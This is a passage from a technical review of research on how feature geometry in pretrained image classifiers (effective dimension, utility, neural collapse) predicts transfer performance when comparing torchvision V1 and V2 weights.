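For corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, by contrast, CIFAR-10 accuracy was the best predictor, though not for every corruption, and the geometric measures were of little use. When the classes stay the same, classification doesn't require the variation within a class. The finding agrees with the surveys of same-class shifts and with the V2 ResNet-50's better results on corrupted pictures.

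### Predicting whether V1 or V2 transfers better

Chou and colleagues then used effective dimension and utility to predict which version in each torchvision pair would transfer better. For each checkpoint, they drew two ImageNet classes at random, took 50 pictures of each, computed the measures and repeated this 100 times. If both measures were higher for one version by more than the combined standard errors, they chose that version. Otherwise they made no prediction.

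The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73.02%. The paper compares this with 37.22% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy, but that figure covers all 180 comparisons, including pairs with no prediction. On the same 126, choosing by ImageNet accuracy is right in 40, or 31.7%. The paper's text gives 15 predicted pairs, 14 for V1 and one for V2. Its table shows 14 pairs, 13 for V1 and one for V2, which matches the 126 comparisons at nine datasets per pair.

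ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline here because it always favours V2. Always choosing V1, without measuring anything, is right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67.5%). The geometric measures differ from that rule only on Wide ResNet-50, where they favoured V2 and V2 won on eight of nine datasets. Their entire seven-comparison advantage over always choosing V1 comes from that one architecture.

Wide ResNet-50 is the one convolutional pair in the table where V2 has the better features overall, and the measures Chou and colleagues had identified on CIFAR-10 correctly mark it as an exception. Its V1 weights have the lowest effective dimension and utility of the 11 older convolutional networks, which fits their unusually poor results on new classes. This is still a real success for the measures, although one correct exception could easily be luck.

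A further test is whether the size of the change in dimension is related to the change in probe accuracy. The table gives the change in dimension for six pairs, along with the average change in probe accuracy over the nine datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Pair | Effective dimension, V1 to V2 | Utility, V1 to V2 | Change in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-1.6GF | 11.06 to 8.60 | 0.933 to 0.909 | −6.4 |
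| RegNetY-16GF | 9.87 to 9.29 | 0.923 to 0.906 | −3.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48 to 9.14 | 0.920 to 0.910 | −2.9 |
| MobileNetV3 Large | 13.07 to 10.06 | 0.956 to 0.924 | −1.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.19 to 10.59 | 0.914 to 0.925 | +2.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 to 6.49 | 0.947 to 0.888 | +2.3 |

Among the eight RegNets, larger drops in dimension went with larger losses, with a correlation of 0.74. Other architectures fit this pattern less well. MobileNetV3 has the largest drop of the 11 convolutional pairs but the smallest loss among the ten where V2 did worse on average. Adding MobileNetV3 and ResNet-152 to the eight RegNets lowers the correlation to 0.21. ViT-L/16 has the largest drop of all, but its features improved. The predictions were right in 80 of 99 comparisons for the convolutional pairs but only 12 of 27 for the transformer pairs, which don't test a change of recipe.

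Effective dimension is also no guide to choosing between architectures. Among the eight RegNets with V1 weights, its correlation with average probe accuracy is −0.58, because the larger networks have lower dimension and better features. The correlation for ImageNet accuracy in the same group is 0.93. These figures support Chou and colleagues' recommendation to use their measures only for comparing several sets of weights for one architecture.

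Chou and colleagues also tried NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and the average distance within classes, alone and in pairs. These predicted the winner correctly 62% to 76% of the time, about as well as the original pair of measures, and some combinations did slightly better. Always choosing V1 would be right in about 62% of all 180 comparisons, so the weakest of these measures may be no better than that. Each measure also leaves different comparisons undecided, so the percentages don't necessarily cover the same ones.

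### Whether compression is the cause

High-dimensional features aren't enough for good transfer. Chou and colleagues point out that untrained networks have very high-dimensional features but transfer badly. Random features vary in many directions, but little of that variation has to do with petals or aircraft engines, and training has to remove some of it before the features are useful. The claim that higher dimension is better can therefore hold only among networks that have already learned to classify about equally well, and Chou and colleagues limit it to those networks.

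Even among such networks, a correlation between geometry and transfer could have several explanations. The training recipe might compress the features, and the compression might then harm transfer. Or the recipe might change which patterns the network detects and lower the dimension only as a side effect, in which case restoring the dimension wouldn't restore accuracy on aircraft. Comparing the torchvision pairs can't show which explanation is right, because too much changes at once between V1 and V2.

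Harun and colleagues' penalty is better evidence for a causal role because it acts directly on the spacing of the features. Raising the temperature in cosine softmax, which tightened the classes and lowered probe accuracy, also supports a causal role. But both interventions may also change what the network learns, and neither used the V2 recipe. A more direct test would be to train a RegNet with the V2 recipe and a penalty strong enough to bring its effective dimension back to V1's level. If its probe accuracy on aircraft stayed near 27% instead of returning to about 42%, compression would be a poor explanation for that loss.

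### When collapse helps transfer

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse can make features more useful for new classes. For two classes, they divide the spread within the classes by the squared distance between their averages:

V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the averages)

If each variance is 1 and the averages are 10 apart, V is 0.01. When V is small for two new classes, a few labelled pictures are enough to locate each class and tell them apart. For k new classes with n training pictures each, Galanti and colleagues prove that a classifier which picks the nearest class average has an expected error of at most

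16 × (k − 1) × V × (1 + 1/n)

With five classes, five pictures of each and V at 0.01, this bound allows an error of up to 77%, which is too loose to be useful. A stricter version gives 13% if there are 500 features and they spread equally in all directions within each class.

They also prove that collapse on the training classes should carry over to new classes, given enough training classes and enough pictures of each. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of this research, stresses the same conditions. In experiments with 5 to 60 training classes, the features of new classes clustered more tightly as the number of training classes grew, and accuracy from five labelled pictures per class also rose.

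This conflicts less with the other results than it first appears to. As Galanti and colleagues added training classes, those classes became less tightly clustered, but the new classes became more tightly clustered and transfer improved. They also note that networks can overfit to the training classes late in training, and using a network from earlier in training improved their results on most of the tests. Hui and colleagues add that the clusters Galanti and colleagues measured on unseen pictures never shrink to points, so "collapse" is a strong word for them.

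The proof also assumes that the new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes. That is roughly true of the pets dataset, where V2 usually did better, but not of the aircraft variants. ImageNet has only one airliner class, and training that pulls its images together shrinks the distance between two variants as well as the spread within each. If the variances fall from 1 to 0.5 while the distance falls from 10 to 5, V doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, and the variants are harder to tell apart even though each cluster is tighter.
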